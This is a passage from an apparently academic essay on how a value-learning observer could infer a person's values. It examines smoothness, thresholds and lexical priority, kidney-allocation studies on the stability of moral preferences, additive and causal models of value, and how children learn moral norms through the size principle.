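The Lipschitz condition forbids jumps and slopes steeper than a constant L. For example, the square root of an amount of money is continuous but not Lipschitz, because its slope grows without limit near zero. If L is 0.5 and Anna values 20 degrees at 1, her value for 21 degrees must lie between 0.5 and 1.5. If L is 100, it could be anywhere from −99 to 101, so the condition does little to help a value learner unless somebody can defend a fairly small L.

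Ok and Weaver translate the condition into a fact about choices. Suppose Anna prefers prospect p to prospect q, and we replace a share λ of the probability in each with some other prospect. Her preference must survive whenever λ is below K / (K + D), where D is the distance between the two replacements and K is a positive number that depends on p and q. So the less likely the replacements are, the further apart they must be to reverse her preference. If K is 1, replacements 9 units apart can't reverse it at a probability below 10 per cent, and replacements 99 units apart can't do so below 1 per cent.

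### Values that seem to jump

Legal ages are a problem for the smoothness assumption. Suppose Anna rates letting a 17-year-old sign for a large loan at −1 and letting an 18-year-old do so at +1. She would presumably give a 19-year-old +1 as well. A Gaussian process with a length scale of 2 years continues the steep rise and predicts 2.35 for the 19-year-old. With a length scale of half a year, it predicts 0.16, because a year away from the nearest rating its prediction has mostly returned to the prior mean of 0. A length scale of about 0.9 years predicts about 1 for the 19-year-old, but only 0.18 for a 20-year-old.

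One can reply that Anna really cares about maturity, which grows gradually, and that the law draws a line at 18 because judging everyone's maturity would be impractical. The jump would then be in the rule, not in her values. This seems plausible for age but less so for consent. Two patients may have the same operation, with the same surgeon and the same scar, even though one agreed to it and the other refused. Consent has degrees, since people can agree under pressure or without quite understanding, but most of us see a large difference between a reluctant yes and a no. Promises are similar, since "I'll come" and "I'll try to come" differ by two words, but only the first is a promise to be there.

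An observer can restore smoothness by including in each case's description whether the patient agreed, and treating cases that differ on this as far apart. But this requires already knowing that consent matters.

Rights are a less serious problem for this assumption than they look. Many people think it is wrong to kill one person to save five but permissible to kill one to save a million. Their verdict must change somewhere in between, but this doesn't require a jump in value. If the killing counts for 1,000 and each life saved counts for 1, every extra life changes the balance by the same small amount, and the verdict flips once more than 1,000 lives are saved. Anna's decision to buy a coat also flips at some price, though the coat doesn't suddenly become worthless to her. A sharp change in what people choose or permit is therefore poor evidence of a jump in what they value.

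Lexical priority is an exception to the assumption that similar cases have similar value. One good has lexical priority over another if any amount of the first, however small, outweighs every amount of the second. Suppose Anna ranks options by the chance of saving a life and considers comfort only to break ties. She prefers even a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a life to a comfortable evening, but when the chance is zero, she prefers the comfortable evening. Her ranking violates the continuity axiom, and if both goods can vary continuously, no utility function can represent it.

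A learner that assumes smoothness would therefore misrepresent somebody who held this view. Probably few people could live by it, though. Anna could never drive to a concert, for example, because almost everything we do slightly changes somebody's risk of death, so comfort would hardly ever decide between two options.

### Small steps to a conclusion many reject

Spectrum arguments challenge the view that some goods or harms can't be traded against others. On a scale of pain from 100 (agony) down to 1 (a mild headache), ten years at level 99 seem worse than one year at level 100, and a hundred years at level 98 seem worse still. If we keep lowering the pain by one level and multiplying its duration by ten, we eventually reach a mild headache lasting 10⁹⁹ years. If each step makes things worse, and "worse than" is transitive, the headache is worse than the year of agony, which many people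 find impossible to believe.

Some accept the conclusion. They point out that nobody can imagine 10⁹⁹ years of anything, so our reaction to the headache may be very weak evidence. Each small step compares two very similar things, and we might expect to judge such comparisons better. But the later steps also involve unimaginable durations, which reduces this advantage.

Another reply denies the kind of continuity that the steps assume and holds that, at some point, no length of a slightly milder pain is worse than what came before. Placing that point between levels 41 and 40, for example, seems arbitrary, though one might add that the boundary is vague. But this reply doesn't require a jump in value. If the badness of a pain at level s lasting t years is s × (1 − e^(−t)), then badness is continuous and even Lipschitz. A year of agony scores 63.2, and ten years at level 99 score 98.996. No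 length of pain at level 98 can score more than 98, so the second step already fails. However, this formula makes twenty years of agony hardly any worse than ten, which is also very hard to believe.

The remaining reply is to deny that "worse than" is transitive. The philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin have both used spectrum arguments to support this denial. Perhaps duration matters most when two pains are about equally intense, and intensity matters most when they are very different. If so, there is no single scale of badness, and anyone who ranks pains this way can be led through a series of swaps that leaves them worse off, like anyone else with circular preferences. Smoothness could still hold, since Benavoli and Azzimonti describe Gaussian processes defined on pairs of options, and some of these processes allow cycles.

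This affects which questions a value learner should ask. If it fits one utility function to a person's answers about the small steps, it has to conclude that the headache is worse, even if it never asks the person to compare the first and last pains directly. If it does ask and the person chooses the headache, no utility function fits all the answers, and a learner that treated one of them as a mistake would be choosing between the philosophical replies without saying so.

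### Thresholds in decisions about kidneys

Some useful evidence on real moral judgements comes from studies that ask members of the public which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025), 20 people explained their decisions about three such pairs in interviews. Ten used thresholds or treated some feature of the patients in another non-linear way. Three cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many. One of the three said that a child's suffering at losing a parent is enormous whether there is one child or two. The same person and three others gave weight to years on the waiting list only between about 5 and 10, having heard that patients on dialysis live for 5 to 10 years on average.

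One interviewee compared patients by the years of life each would gain, and considered their dependents only if those numbers were close (within five years, say). This rule is nearly lexical priority, and it can produce a cycle.

| Patient | Years of life gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 |
| B | 16 | 1 |
| C | 12 | 2 |

The rule ranks B above A and C above B, because in each pair the years are close and the higher-ranked patient has more dependents. But it ranks A above C, because a difference of eight years is not close. So a rule that sounds sensible for a hospital can have the structure that Rachels and Temkin describe, though the interviewee might well have changed it after seeing the cycle.

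What people say about their decisions may not match how they decide. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, fitted a separate flexible curve for each feature to the choices of 55 people from two earlier kidney studies. For one person, the difference between no dependents and one mattered much more than the difference between one and two. On average, though, the curves predicted new choices hardly any better than a model in which each feature counted in proportion to its size. Both were right 90 per cent of the time in one study, and in the other the curves were right 90 per cent of the time and the simpler model 89 per cent. For simulated people who used thresholds and similar rules, the curves were right 89 per cent of the time and the simpler model 85 per cent. Perhaps thresholds affect fewer real decisions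 than the interviews suggest. The data also can't show whether the person who gave most weight to the first dependent had a threshold or just a steep curve, because every patient in the study had 0, 1 or 2 dependents.

A wrong assumption about thresholds can also lead a learner to choose worse questions. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024), a simulated learner assumed that each feature mattered in proportion to its size, while the simulated people used rules such as whether a patient was over 50. Choosing the most informative question each time, which normally reduces the number of questions needed, worked little better than asking at random, and sometimes worse.

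### The same case twice

Identical cases are at distance zero, so anyone who values similar cases similarly should judge them the same way. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues tested this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024). Over two weeks, they repeated six pairs of patients, hidden among other pairs, and shuffled the order of patients and features. They chose three pairs on which they expected nearly everyone to agree and three they expected to be controversial. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues ran a larger study of the same kind in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), again with six repeated pairs.

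| | Boerstler and colleagues, Study One | Boerstler and colleagues, Study Two | Keswani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 19 | 52 | 404 |
| Sessions | Up to 10 | Up to 10 | 3 to 5 |
| Pairs per session | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Features per patient | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| How often people departed from their own usual answer | 1% or less on easy pairs, 5–10% on controversial ones | 1% or less on easy pairs, 12–14% on controversial ones | 6–20%, more on harder pairs |

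(The abstract of *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* gives 10 to 18 per cent for controversial pairs, which is higher than the detailed results.)

Two answers to the same question conflict more often than these figures suggest, because someone who departs from their usual answer 14 per cent of the time will give different answers on two occasions about 24 per cent of the time. Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In Study Two, linear models from two sessions with the same person agreed on 83 per cent of pairs on average, compared with 78 per cent for models of two different people. Sixty answers are too few to fit a model exactly, but this explains only part of the disagreement. Models of a simulated person who always followed one rule agreed on 89 per cent of pairs.

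No function of the patients' features, smooth or not, can give two values to the same pair, so a learner has to allow for noise. In a Gaussian process, noise with variance σ² shrinks the expected value after a single rating from k to k / (1 + σ²). With a variance of 0.5, the prediction for 21 degrees based on Anna's rating of 20 degrees would fall from 0.88 to 0.59.

The pattern of instability fits smooth values fairly well. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain it, because people took longer over the controversial answers that departed from their usual ones (for one pair, an average of 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1). They were also less stable when their other answers implied that they valued the two patients nearly equally, as we would expect if value changes gradually and noise decides the close calls. Somebody who reliably applied a lexical rule would have few close calls and should be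 stable even on hard pairs.

But noise can also hide thresholds. Suppose Anna ignores waiting time until it passes a limit, and that limit varies from day to day between four and six years. On any given day her judgement jumps at the limit, but her average judgement over many days rises gradually with waiting time. An observer who saw only the average would infer that her values are smooth.

A noise term also treats every change of mind as a mistake. Four of the 20 interviewees changed an opinion while talking it through. One had said that a patient's ability to work shouldn't matter, then began to use it as a sign of quality of life. In their larger study, Keswani and colleagues found that many of the more stable participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. We can't tell why from their choices alone. They may have been tired, in which case the early sessions are the better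 guide to their values, or they may have worked out what they cared about, in which case the late sessions are.

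## Assuming that value divides into independent parts

Smoothness lets an observer predict only cases close to ones Anna has already judged. If value divides into parts that contribute separately, the observer can also predict cases unlike any she has judged, as long as their parts are familiar. Anna may never have considered a large flat by the sea for €500 a month. But an observer who knows how much she values large flats, living by the sea and paying €500 could add those values up.

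### Adding up the parts

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses the choice of a flat to explain when this works. Value is additively separable if each feature has its own function V and the value of the whole is the sum:

u(size, location, cost) = V₁(size) + V₂(location) + V₃(cost)

The functions can have any shape, so an extra square metre can matter less in a big flat than in a small one, and a feature can have a threshold. But no feature may change how much another one matters. The features also mustn't overlap. If Anna gives points for a good location, a short commute and getting up later, she counts one advantage three times.

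The assumption greatly reduces how much an observer has to learn. Flats that differ in ten yes-or-no features come in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds. With one kind as the zero point, the observer would have to learn 1,023 numbers without the assumption, but only ten if value is additive, one for the difference each feature makes. In principle, the observer could ask Anna about one basic flat and ten others that each differ from it in a single feature, and then predict what she would think of the remaining 1,013.

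Her choices can also show that the assumption is false. Suppose she prefers a larger central flat to a smaller one on the beach when both cost £500, but prefers the beach flat when both cost £400. No additive function can produce these preferences, because in each comparison the price adds the same amount to the value of both flats. Her preferences are strongly separable if the features two options share never affect which one she prefers. Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that if at least three features matter, complete and transitive preferences fit an additive function exactly when they are strongly separable (with a technical condition if there are infinitely many options).

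### Value given something else

Anna's preferences will fail this test somewhere. If a library copy of a novel is worth 8 to her and a copy from the shop is also worth 8, having both might be worth 8.5. A weaker assumption allows some parts to interact and needs a way to express what one thing is worth when another is already there:

u(x given y) = u(x, y) − u(y)

Given the library copy, the shop copy is worth 8.5 − 8 = 0.5. Vassend takes this definition of conditional value from earlier work and proves that, under mild conditions, any other definition would make the value depend on an arbitrary choice of scale.

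Two things x and y are independent in value if u(x given y) = u(x), and their joint value is then the sum of their separate values. They are conditionally independent given z if u(x given y and z) = u(x given z). For example, an umbrella is worth more to Anna when it rains. But once we know whether she gets wet, the only thing left to count is the nuisance of carrying the umbrella, which is about the same in any weather. So the umbrella and the rain are independent in value given whether Anna gets wet, but not otherwise.

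### Letting causes decide what can interact

An observer still has to know which parts interact. Vassend proposes using a causal graph to work this out, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. If we hold a variable's direct effects fixed, its value should not depend on anything else in the graph, except possibly its own causes. This is the causal Markov condition for value, and it defines locality precisely.

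Vassend models the condition on a well-known one about probability. Once we know the direct causes of something, nothing except its own effects helps us predict it any better. For instance, a barometer doesn't help us predict a storm if we already know the air pressure. For value, the direction is reversed, because causes get much of their value from their effects.

In Vassend's main example, a doctor considers giving a patient an antibiotic. It may relieve the symptoms and may cause an adverse reaction, and both affect the patient's length of stay and final health. The reaction is more likely if the patient has a certain risk factor, so the value of giving the antibiotic depends on whether the patient has it. But once we suppose either that the patient will have a reaction or that they won't, the risk factor makes no further difference to that value.

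The doctor still has to consider the risk factor, because it changes the probability of a reaction and therefore the expected value of treatment. The condition restricts only what the antibiotic is worth given particular effects. If researchers found that the supposed risk factor doesn't influence reactions or anything else the antibiotic affects, the condition would make the antibiotic and the risk factor completely independent in value.

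The total value is then a sum of terms, one for each variable, and each term depends only on that variable and its direct effects. Vassend gives some illustrative numbers:

| Variable | Direct effects to hold fixed | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| High final welfare | None | 100 |
| Long stay | Welfare | −10 |
| Symptom relief | Stay, welfare | 10 |
| Adverse reaction | Stay, welfare | −30 |
| Antibiotic | Relief, reaction | 5 with relief and no reaction, −15 with both |

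A treated patient who gets relief, has no reaction, leaves early and ends up well scores 100 + 10 + 5 = 115. If the hospital starts giving everyone a drug that prevents the reaction, the antibiotic no longer has that effect, so somebody has to reconsider the antibiotic's own term. Vassend supposes that it drops from 5 to 2, which makes the total 112. The other numbers for this patient stay the same, which is the condition's main practical attraction. The condition also requires far fewer numbers than an unrestricted function. With ten yes-or-no variables that have at most two direct effects each, 10 × 2³ = 80 numbers are enough.

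The graph must include every effect that two of its variables share, a requirement Vassend calls value sufficiency. If we left out the adverse reaction, the antibiotic and the risk factor would look unconnected, and the condition would wrongly imply that they are independent. Similarly, Anna may think orange juice is worth the same to her whatever medicine she takes, until she learns that combining the juice with her medicine makes her ill. Nobody can be sure that a graph includes every such effect. Vassend replies that all decisions rely on this assumption anyway, and that including a missing effect later only changes the terms for its direct causes and adds a term for the effect itself.

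### Why values should follow causes

Vassend offers the condition as a norm and derives it from three premises. The first, child mediation, requires that once we fix a variable's direct effects, its later effects don't change what the variable itself contributes. This seems reasonable because a cause can produce its later effects only through its direct ones. The second, modularity, requires that intervening on one variable leaves values unchanged in any part of the graph it doesn't touch. The third comes from causal decision theory, the view that we should choose acts for what they cause. This premise requires that once we fix all the effects of an intervention, nothing else matters to its value.

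The proof is most useful to people who already accept causal decision theory or something close to it. Anyone who thinks an act's value can depend on how its result compares with something it doesn't affect will reject the last premise, and the proof gives them no reason to reconsider. Vassend claims only that the premises are sufficient and apply widely. He also argues that the condition suits some people who don't judge acts by their consequences. For example, someone who judges an act by its motive can accept it, because a motive is a cause of the act.

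Another argument for the condition is that reinforcement learning already uses a special case of it. If each state leads only to the next, and what a state contributes doesn't depend on what follows, the condition reduces to adding up rewards step by step. Vassend suggests using the condition to narrow down the reward functions that fit somebody's behaviour. However, an observer who uses it this way will infer values that satisfy the condition whether or not the person's values do.

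### Inferring one value from another

De Font-Reaulx also follows causes, but makes a claim about what people are actually like. His answer to the value generalization problem is that we value most things as means to a few more basic ones, so an observer can infer values from other values as well as from behaviour. For example, he has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because the cousin presumably wants to stay healthy.

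He writes the value of an outcome o as its intrinsic value r(o) plus its impact on each outcome x that it influences:

V(o) = r(o) + the sum of Impact(o, x) over all the x

Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x given o) + V(not x)P(not x given o)] − [V(x)P(x given not o) + V(not x)P(not x given not o)]

The first bracket is the expected value if o happens, as far as x is concerned, and the second is the expected value if it doesn't. In his example, Miriam gets vaccinated against flu. Say flu is worth −100 to her and avoiding it is worth 0, and she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 10 per cent to 4 per cent. The impact is (−100 × 0.04) − (−100 × 0.10) = −4 + 10 = 6. If a sore arm gives the vaccination an intrinsic value of −1, its total value is 5. For somebody whose risk is 4 per cent with or without the vaccine, the impact is 0 and the total is −1.

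De Font-Reaulx notes that these ordinary conditional probabilities are a simplification. Suppose Miriam gets vaccinated only in years with a bad epidemic. Her vaccination is then evidence of an epidemic, so the vaccine can look harmful. The formula should therefore use the probability of flu if somebody intervened to vaccinate her without changing the usual causes of her vaccination.

We can also work backwards from choices to values. Suppose we don't know how much Miriam dislikes flu, but we see her accept a sore arm, worth −1, to cut her risk by 6 percentage points. If she chose sensibly, avoiding flu must be worth at least 1 ÷ 0.06, or about 17. We can then predict that she would want a nasal spray that is as unpleasant as a sore arm and cuts the risk by 8 points, even though nobody has seen her choose one. The lower risk would be worth at least 1.3 to her, which outweighs the −1 for the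 unpleasantness.

But she may have got vaccinated to avoid infecting her grandmother. In that case, a spray that protects her but doesn't stop her from passing on the virus would be useless to her. The formula also allows that she likes being vaccinated for its own sake, since r(o) can be any number. De Font-Reaulx criticises standard methods for leading to that conclusion, but his formula avoids it only if the observer also assumes that people value few things intrinsically. That assumption seems good for vaccinations, but it is much less clear for friendship or freedom.

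The formula also assumes independence, because it adds up the impacts on different outcomes. If the vaccine also makes it more likely that Miriam can go on holiday, and V(no flu) already includes the holiday, adding the holiday separately counts it twice, as with the short commute. And if a holiday is worth little to her when she has flu, no single number for the holiday will give the right total.

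### When the whole is not the sum of its parts

G. E. Moore warned in 1903 that the value of a whole may bear no regular proportion to the values of its parts. His example, in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the opening chapter of *Principia Ethica*, is somebody's awareness of a beautiful object. The object has little or no value if nobody is aware of it, and being aware of something often has little value either, but the two together are very valuable. If each is worth 1 on its own, the whole might be worth 50. Moore calls such wholes organic. He thinks each part keeps the same value it had outside the whole, so an observer could know the value of every part exactly and still be badly wrong about the total.

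This is a serious problem for additivity, but less so for Vassend's condition. The beautiful object directly causes the awareness, so the condition lets them interact. A picture is a harder case because, as Moore points out, its parts may all be essential to its value without causing one another. A defender of the condition can answer that the parts have a shared effect, the viewer's experience, which the graph has to include. That answer works only if a picture's composition has no value when nobody is looking at it.

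*The additive fallacy* (Kagan, 1988) objects to a common kind of moral argument that assumes additivity. *The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown, 2020) illustrates this kind of argument with an example from James Rachels. Two men each set out to drown a cousin. One drowns him. The other finds his cousin already drowning and just watches. Both seem equally bad, so Rachels concludes that the difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter in itself, and therefore doesn't matter in euthanasia either.

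The conclusion follows only if killing makes the same difference in every case. Suppose instead that an act is as bad as its worst feature, with malice counting for 10 and killing for 6. Both drownings then score 10, but a doctor without malice scores 6 for killing a patient and 0 for letting the patient die. A value learner that varies one feature at a time against a single background can make the same mistake. Anna might rate the two drownings equally and still care a great deal whether a doctor kills a patient or lets the patient die.

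In *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, Keeling discusses an example by John Horty, in which heat and rain are each a reason not to go for a run, but the combination is less of a problem because rain makes the heat more bearable. Suppose Anna runs when it is hot and wet or cool and dry, and stays at home otherwise. Under any additive score,

(hot, dry) + (cool, wet) = (hot, wet) + (cool, dry)

because both sides add up the same four numbers. If running has a positive score exactly when she runs, the left side is negative and the right side positive, so no weights for heat and rain can fit.

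Jonathan Dancy goes further than Moore. According to his holism about reasons, a feature that counts against an act in one situation may count for nothing in another, or even count in its favour. Tsu, in *Reason Holism, Individuation and Embeddedness*, gives the example that a statement's being a lie is normally a reason against making it, but can be a reason in favour in a game of bluff. For Dancy, the game changes how the lie itself counts, rather than adding a further reason that outweighs the badness of lying.

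If Dancy is right, an observer can't learn the value of lying once and then reuse it. Conditional value can express the example, since u(lie given game) can differ from u(lie given no game), but the observer still needs to know which circumstances make such a difference. The observer can learn them if there are only a few. If almost any circumstance can matter, as Dancy's view suggests, it isn't safe to assume additivity or a causal graph with few arrows. But it would then be hard to explain how children learn what is wrong with lying from a modest number of examples.

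### Adding whatever is missing

In *Is value additive?*, Schwarz defends additivity in general by suggesting that whenever the values of the parts don't add up to the value of the whole, we have left out something of value. For example, he likes cycling and he likes music, but not both at once, because then he can't concentrate on either. So being able to concentrate must be another thing he cares about.

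He applies this to a view often attributed to Kant, that happiness makes things better when the happy person is virtuous and worse when the person is vicious. Simple addition can't produce this, but it can if we add a value for people getting what they deserve. With 4 points for virtue, 2 for happiness and 5 for desert, the totals are:

| | Happy | Unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 4 + 2 + 5 = 11 | 4 |
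| Vicious | 2 | 5 |

The same change works for the runner if we replace heat and rain with comfort, and for the lie if what matters is deceiving somebody who hasn't agreed to it. In each case the new feature also seems to explain the judgement better than the old ones.

Additivity rules out nothing if we can always add another feature. Schwarz accepts that it is compatible with any ranking of complete outcomes, and treats it as a rule for identifying what we ultimately value. Brown reaches a similar conclusion about propositions. He first shows that a simple version of additivity is absurd. If "X and Y" is always worth the value of X plus the value of Y, then "X and X" is worth twice as much as X. Since "X and X" is the same proposition as X, X must be worth nothing. Once Brown corrects the definition to avoid counting anything twice, it fits almost any assignment of values to wholes, including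 Kant's.

The new features also can't vary independently. Nobody can be virtuous and happy without getting what they deserve, so we can't hold happiness and desert fixed while changing only virtue. Keeling points out that separability can hold trivially when some combinations are impossible.

This matters for a value learner because it needs more numbers as it allows for more interactions. Ten yes-or-no features have 45 pairs, so a learner that allows for an interaction in every pair needs 55 numbers instead of ten. One that also allows for interactions among three features needs 175, and allowing every possible interaction brings the total back to 1,023. Schwarz's rule may be a good way to think about ethics, but an observer who wants to predict Anna's values must also assume that she cares about only a few such combinations.

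### Equality between people who never meet

Vassend's condition rules out more than properly defined additivity does, so it is easier to test. Suppose two people live on separate islands. Neither knows the other exists, nothing either does affects the other, and nobody else will ever hear about them. Many people would still think it unfair if one lived much better than the other. On a mild version of this view, the value of the situation is the sum of the two people's welfare levels minus half the difference between those levels.

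| | Second islander at 2 | Second islander at 8 | Gain from helping the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| First islander at 2 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| First islander at 8 | 7 | 16 | 9 |

Neither islander's welfare causes the other's, and the two have no effects in common. The condition therefore implies that they are independent in value, so helping the second islander must be worth the same in both rows. An observer who was certain of the condition could never conclude that Anna cares about this kind of equality, no matter how often she said she did, and would have to treat her answers as mistakes.

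Vassend limits the condition to variables that can stand in causal relations, which excludes abstract claims such as "utilitarianism is true". The condition still applies to the equality case, because it restricts how the values of the two welfare levels combine, and welfare levels are ordinary causal variables. A defender could reply that equality is a comparison of the two levels and not something they cause, but making an exception for that reason would concede the objection.

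A better reply is that independence is compatible with much of what egalitarians want. If we score a distribution by adding up the square roots of each person's welfare, an equal split of 10 units scores √5 + √5 ≈ 4.5, while a split of 9 and 1 scores √9 + √1 = 4. This rule favours helping whoever is worse off, without comparing people. It doesn't give egalitarians everything, because raising the second islander from 2 to 8 still adds the same value however well off the first one is.

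The defender can also deny that the comparison matters. If it did, the value of curing a patient could depend on how well people live on a planet we can never reach, and a doctor would in principle have a reason to find out. Most of us would find this strange. Perhaps inequality between the islanders bothers us because we are used to inequalities that cause resentment or that somebody could have prevented. This reply seems to be the defender's strongest, though a committed egalitarian can accept the strange conclusion.

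Inequality that somebody causes is a different case. Vassend points out that two things with no shared effects can still interact once we take a common cause into account. For example, if one antibiotic both relieves symptoms and causes an adverse reaction, the relief can partly make up for the reaction, and the antibiotic's own term includes this offset. Similarly, if a government directly sets two people's incomes, the term for its policy can include a penalty for the gap between them. The condition therefore allows the complaint that a government has distributed incomes unfairly. The unseen picture could get its value in a similar way, since the same painter made all its parts.

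### Desert and history

Desert looks easier to accommodate, because the condition doesn't screen off a variable's causes. Suppose a man steals a bicycle and this directly leads to a fine. If someone thinks the fine is less bad when the man is guilty, its value depends on the theft, which the condition allows. Vassend stresses that the condition is weaker in this respect than strict consequentialism, on which a state's history shouldn't affect its value.

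However, the permission is narrower than it looks. Fines usually follow verdicts, and if the theft affects the fine only through the verdict, then the verdict is the theft's only direct effect. Once we fix the verdict, the condition makes the value of the theft independent of the fine. Vassend proves that independence of value is symmetric, so the value of the fine must also be independent of the theft. It follows that, given a guilty verdict, fining an innocent man is no worse than fining the thief, which hardly anyone who believes in desert would accept.

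Windfalls raise a similar problem. If a murderer wins the lottery, the crimes didn't cause the win. Unless the crimes and the win share an effect, or we take a common cause into account, the condition implies that the win is exactly as good as it would have been for a virtuous person. This contradicts the view attributed to Kant.

The defender could leave the verdict out of the graph, so that the theft again counts as a direct cause of the fine. But then whether desert matters depends on how much detail someone chose to include. The defender could instead add a shared effect, such as the resentment an innocent man feels when he has to pay. That resentment explains part of what is wrong with the fine, but most believers in desert would object even if he felt none because he had been drunk that night and believed he was guilty.

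Taking the law as a common cause works better. A law against theft directly affects both whether people steal and whether courts fine them, so its term can subtract value for every innocent person who is fined. The totals then match what a believer in desert would want. This is a slightly odd description of the wrong, since we would normally say that something bad happened to the man, not that the law was worse because of him. The oddness may not matter to an observer who only needs to predict which outcomes Anna prefers, but the observer would have to know that she cares about desert before thinking to add the law to the graph.

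## Using the assumptions people make when they learn norms

Anna had to learn that courts should fine thieves and leave innocent men alone. She probably learned it from a few remarks and examples that also fit many other rules. Children who learn norms from so little must add assumptions of their own, and an observer could use the same assumptions to work out which norms Anna holds.

### Why learners might be a good guide

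A norm lasts only if each generation learns it from the one before. Suppose a village teaches a broad rule that you mustn't drive goats into the crops or leave them there if you find them. In each generation, 10 per cent of children whose parents hold this rule learn only the narrow part about driving goats in, while 1 per cent of children whose parents hold the narrow rule learn the broad one. After ten generations, 37 per cent of the village holds the broad rule, and in the long run 9 per cent does. If norms change like this, the ones that survive will mostly have the form that learners expect. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, borrow a similar idea from linguistics, where researchers explain changes in a language by how children learn it.

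Children get little evidence about the norms they learn. *Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023) cites an analysis of family conversations in which parents seldom taught moral rules explicitly, and when they did, they mostly said things like "no!" or "don't!". Children also rarely hear whom a rule doesn't cover. They still end up with fairly similar norms, which fits Armstrong and Mindermann's view that people understand each other because they share assumptions.

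### The size principle

One of these assumptions may be a piece of ordinary statistics called the size principle. If a rule forbids a certain number of kinds of act, and each example is equally likely to be any of them, then

P(n examples | rule) = (1 / number of kinds the rule forbids)ⁿ

Suppose a narrow school rule forbids three acts: taking a classmate's pen, lunch or coat. A broad rule forbids six, because it also covers standing by while someone else takes any one of them. A new pupil sees a teacher tell off four children, all for taking something. These examples have a probability of (1/3)⁴ = 1/81 under the narrow rule and (1/6)⁴ = 1/1,296 under the broad rule. They therefore favour the narrow rule by 16 to 1, although both rules forbid everything the pupil saw. If the broad rule were true, the pupil would probably have seen at least one child told off for standing by.

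May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, explains the idea with dice. A friend picks a die with between six and ten sides and rolls it 12 times without getting anything above 5. Any of the dice could produce these rolls, but the six-sided die is about 459 times as likely to do so as the ten-sided one.

The examples here favour the narrow rule, unlike in Anna's commute, where every hypothesis gave her choices the same probability. But how strongly they favour it depends on how the examples came about. Teachers probably notice taking far more often than standing by. If nine in ten of the offences they punish under the broad rule are takings, that rule gives four takings in a row a probability of 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66, and the examples favour the narrow rule by only about 1.5 to 1.

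### Acts and outcomes

In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016) use the size principle to explain why people read rules as forbidding acts rather than outcomes. An act-based rule forbids producing an outcome, such as goats in the crops, while a consequence-based rule also forbids allowing it. Everything that breaks the act-based rule also breaks the consequence-based one, so the act-based rule is the smaller hypothesis, and a child who hears only about people producing the outcome has good reason to prefer it. Other psychologists had explained such distinctions by emotional reactions or innate moral knowledge.

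May extends the same reasoning to intentions. Someone might make a classmate cry to create a diversion, or set off the fire alarm knowing that it will make the classmate cry. The harms people intend are a subset of the harms they foresee, so a child who hears only about intended harm should infer the narrower rule. However, May points out that many everyday wrongs are omissions or side effects, such as unpaid debts, unanswered emails and forgotten birthdays. The size principle can allow for this, because one telling-off for an omission rules out a rule that covers only acts. But a theory of moral learning has to explain these broader rules too.

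### Whom a rule covers

Partington and colleagues tested the size principle on 480 adults, using an imaginary island with two groups called Hibbles and Glerks. About a third of each group wore a ribbon. Participants saw four members of one group, all wearing ribbons, and learned that each was breaking a rule. They then said whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was breaking it too. The researchers varied the share of the population that belonged to the group in the examples.

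| Size of the group with the four violations | Prediction for an unbiased learner | Adults who extended the rule to the other group | Prior odds on the broad rule needed to explain the adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the island | Under 1% | 28% | 243 to 1 |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | 10 to 1 |
| 80% | 29% | 48% | 2 to 1 |

The middle row matches the earlier 16 to 1 example, since the broad rule covers twice as many islanders as the narrow one. People responded to the size of the group, as the principle predicts, but they were much more willing to extend the rule than an unbiased learner would be. Partington and colleagues conclude that people start out favouring inclusive rules.

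The last column, which treats the share of participants giving an answer as a degree of belief, suggests that this can't be the whole explanation, because no single prior fits all three rows. People seem to give the coincidence less weight than it has in the formula, perhaps because they doubt that anyone drew the four examples at random.

A second study tested 120 children. The seven- and eight-year-olds behaved much like the adults, but the five- and six-year-olds usually applied the rule to everybody, even when the examples came from a small minority.

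Learners need some bias of this kind, because the smallest rule that fits four examples forbids only those four acts. A learner with no prior preference would always choose that rule and never generalise.

### Learning what rules are usually like

Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, address another gap in the size principle. Nichols and colleagues had found that people inferred an act-based rule after seeing one person intentionally cause an outcome. With the sizes in the school example, one case favours the narrow rule by only 2 to 1, which seems too little to explain that inference.

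Ayars and Nichols suggest people have noticed that most rules are act-based, so they expect the next one to be too. A belief about what kinds of rules there are is an overhypothesis, a term from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. If a learner thinks nine rules in ten are act-based, the odds that a new rule is act-based start at 9 to 1, and one example raises them to 18 to 1.

They tested whether experience can change this expectation in three experiments:

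| What participants learned first | How they interpreted a new rule |
|---|---|
| Three consequence-based rules, or three act-based rules | Those who had learned consequence-based rules were more likely to think it forbade allowing the outcome |
| Three consequence-based rules, or just one | Those who had learned three were more likely to think it was consequence-based |
| Laws that punish accidents, or laws that punish only acts | Those who had seen the accident-based laws were more likely to think it covered accidents |

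A simple model gives the same pattern. Suppose a learner begins by treating every possible proportion of consequence-based rules as equally probable. After c consequence-based rules and a act-based ones, the probability that the next is consequence-based is

(c + 1) / (a + c + 2)

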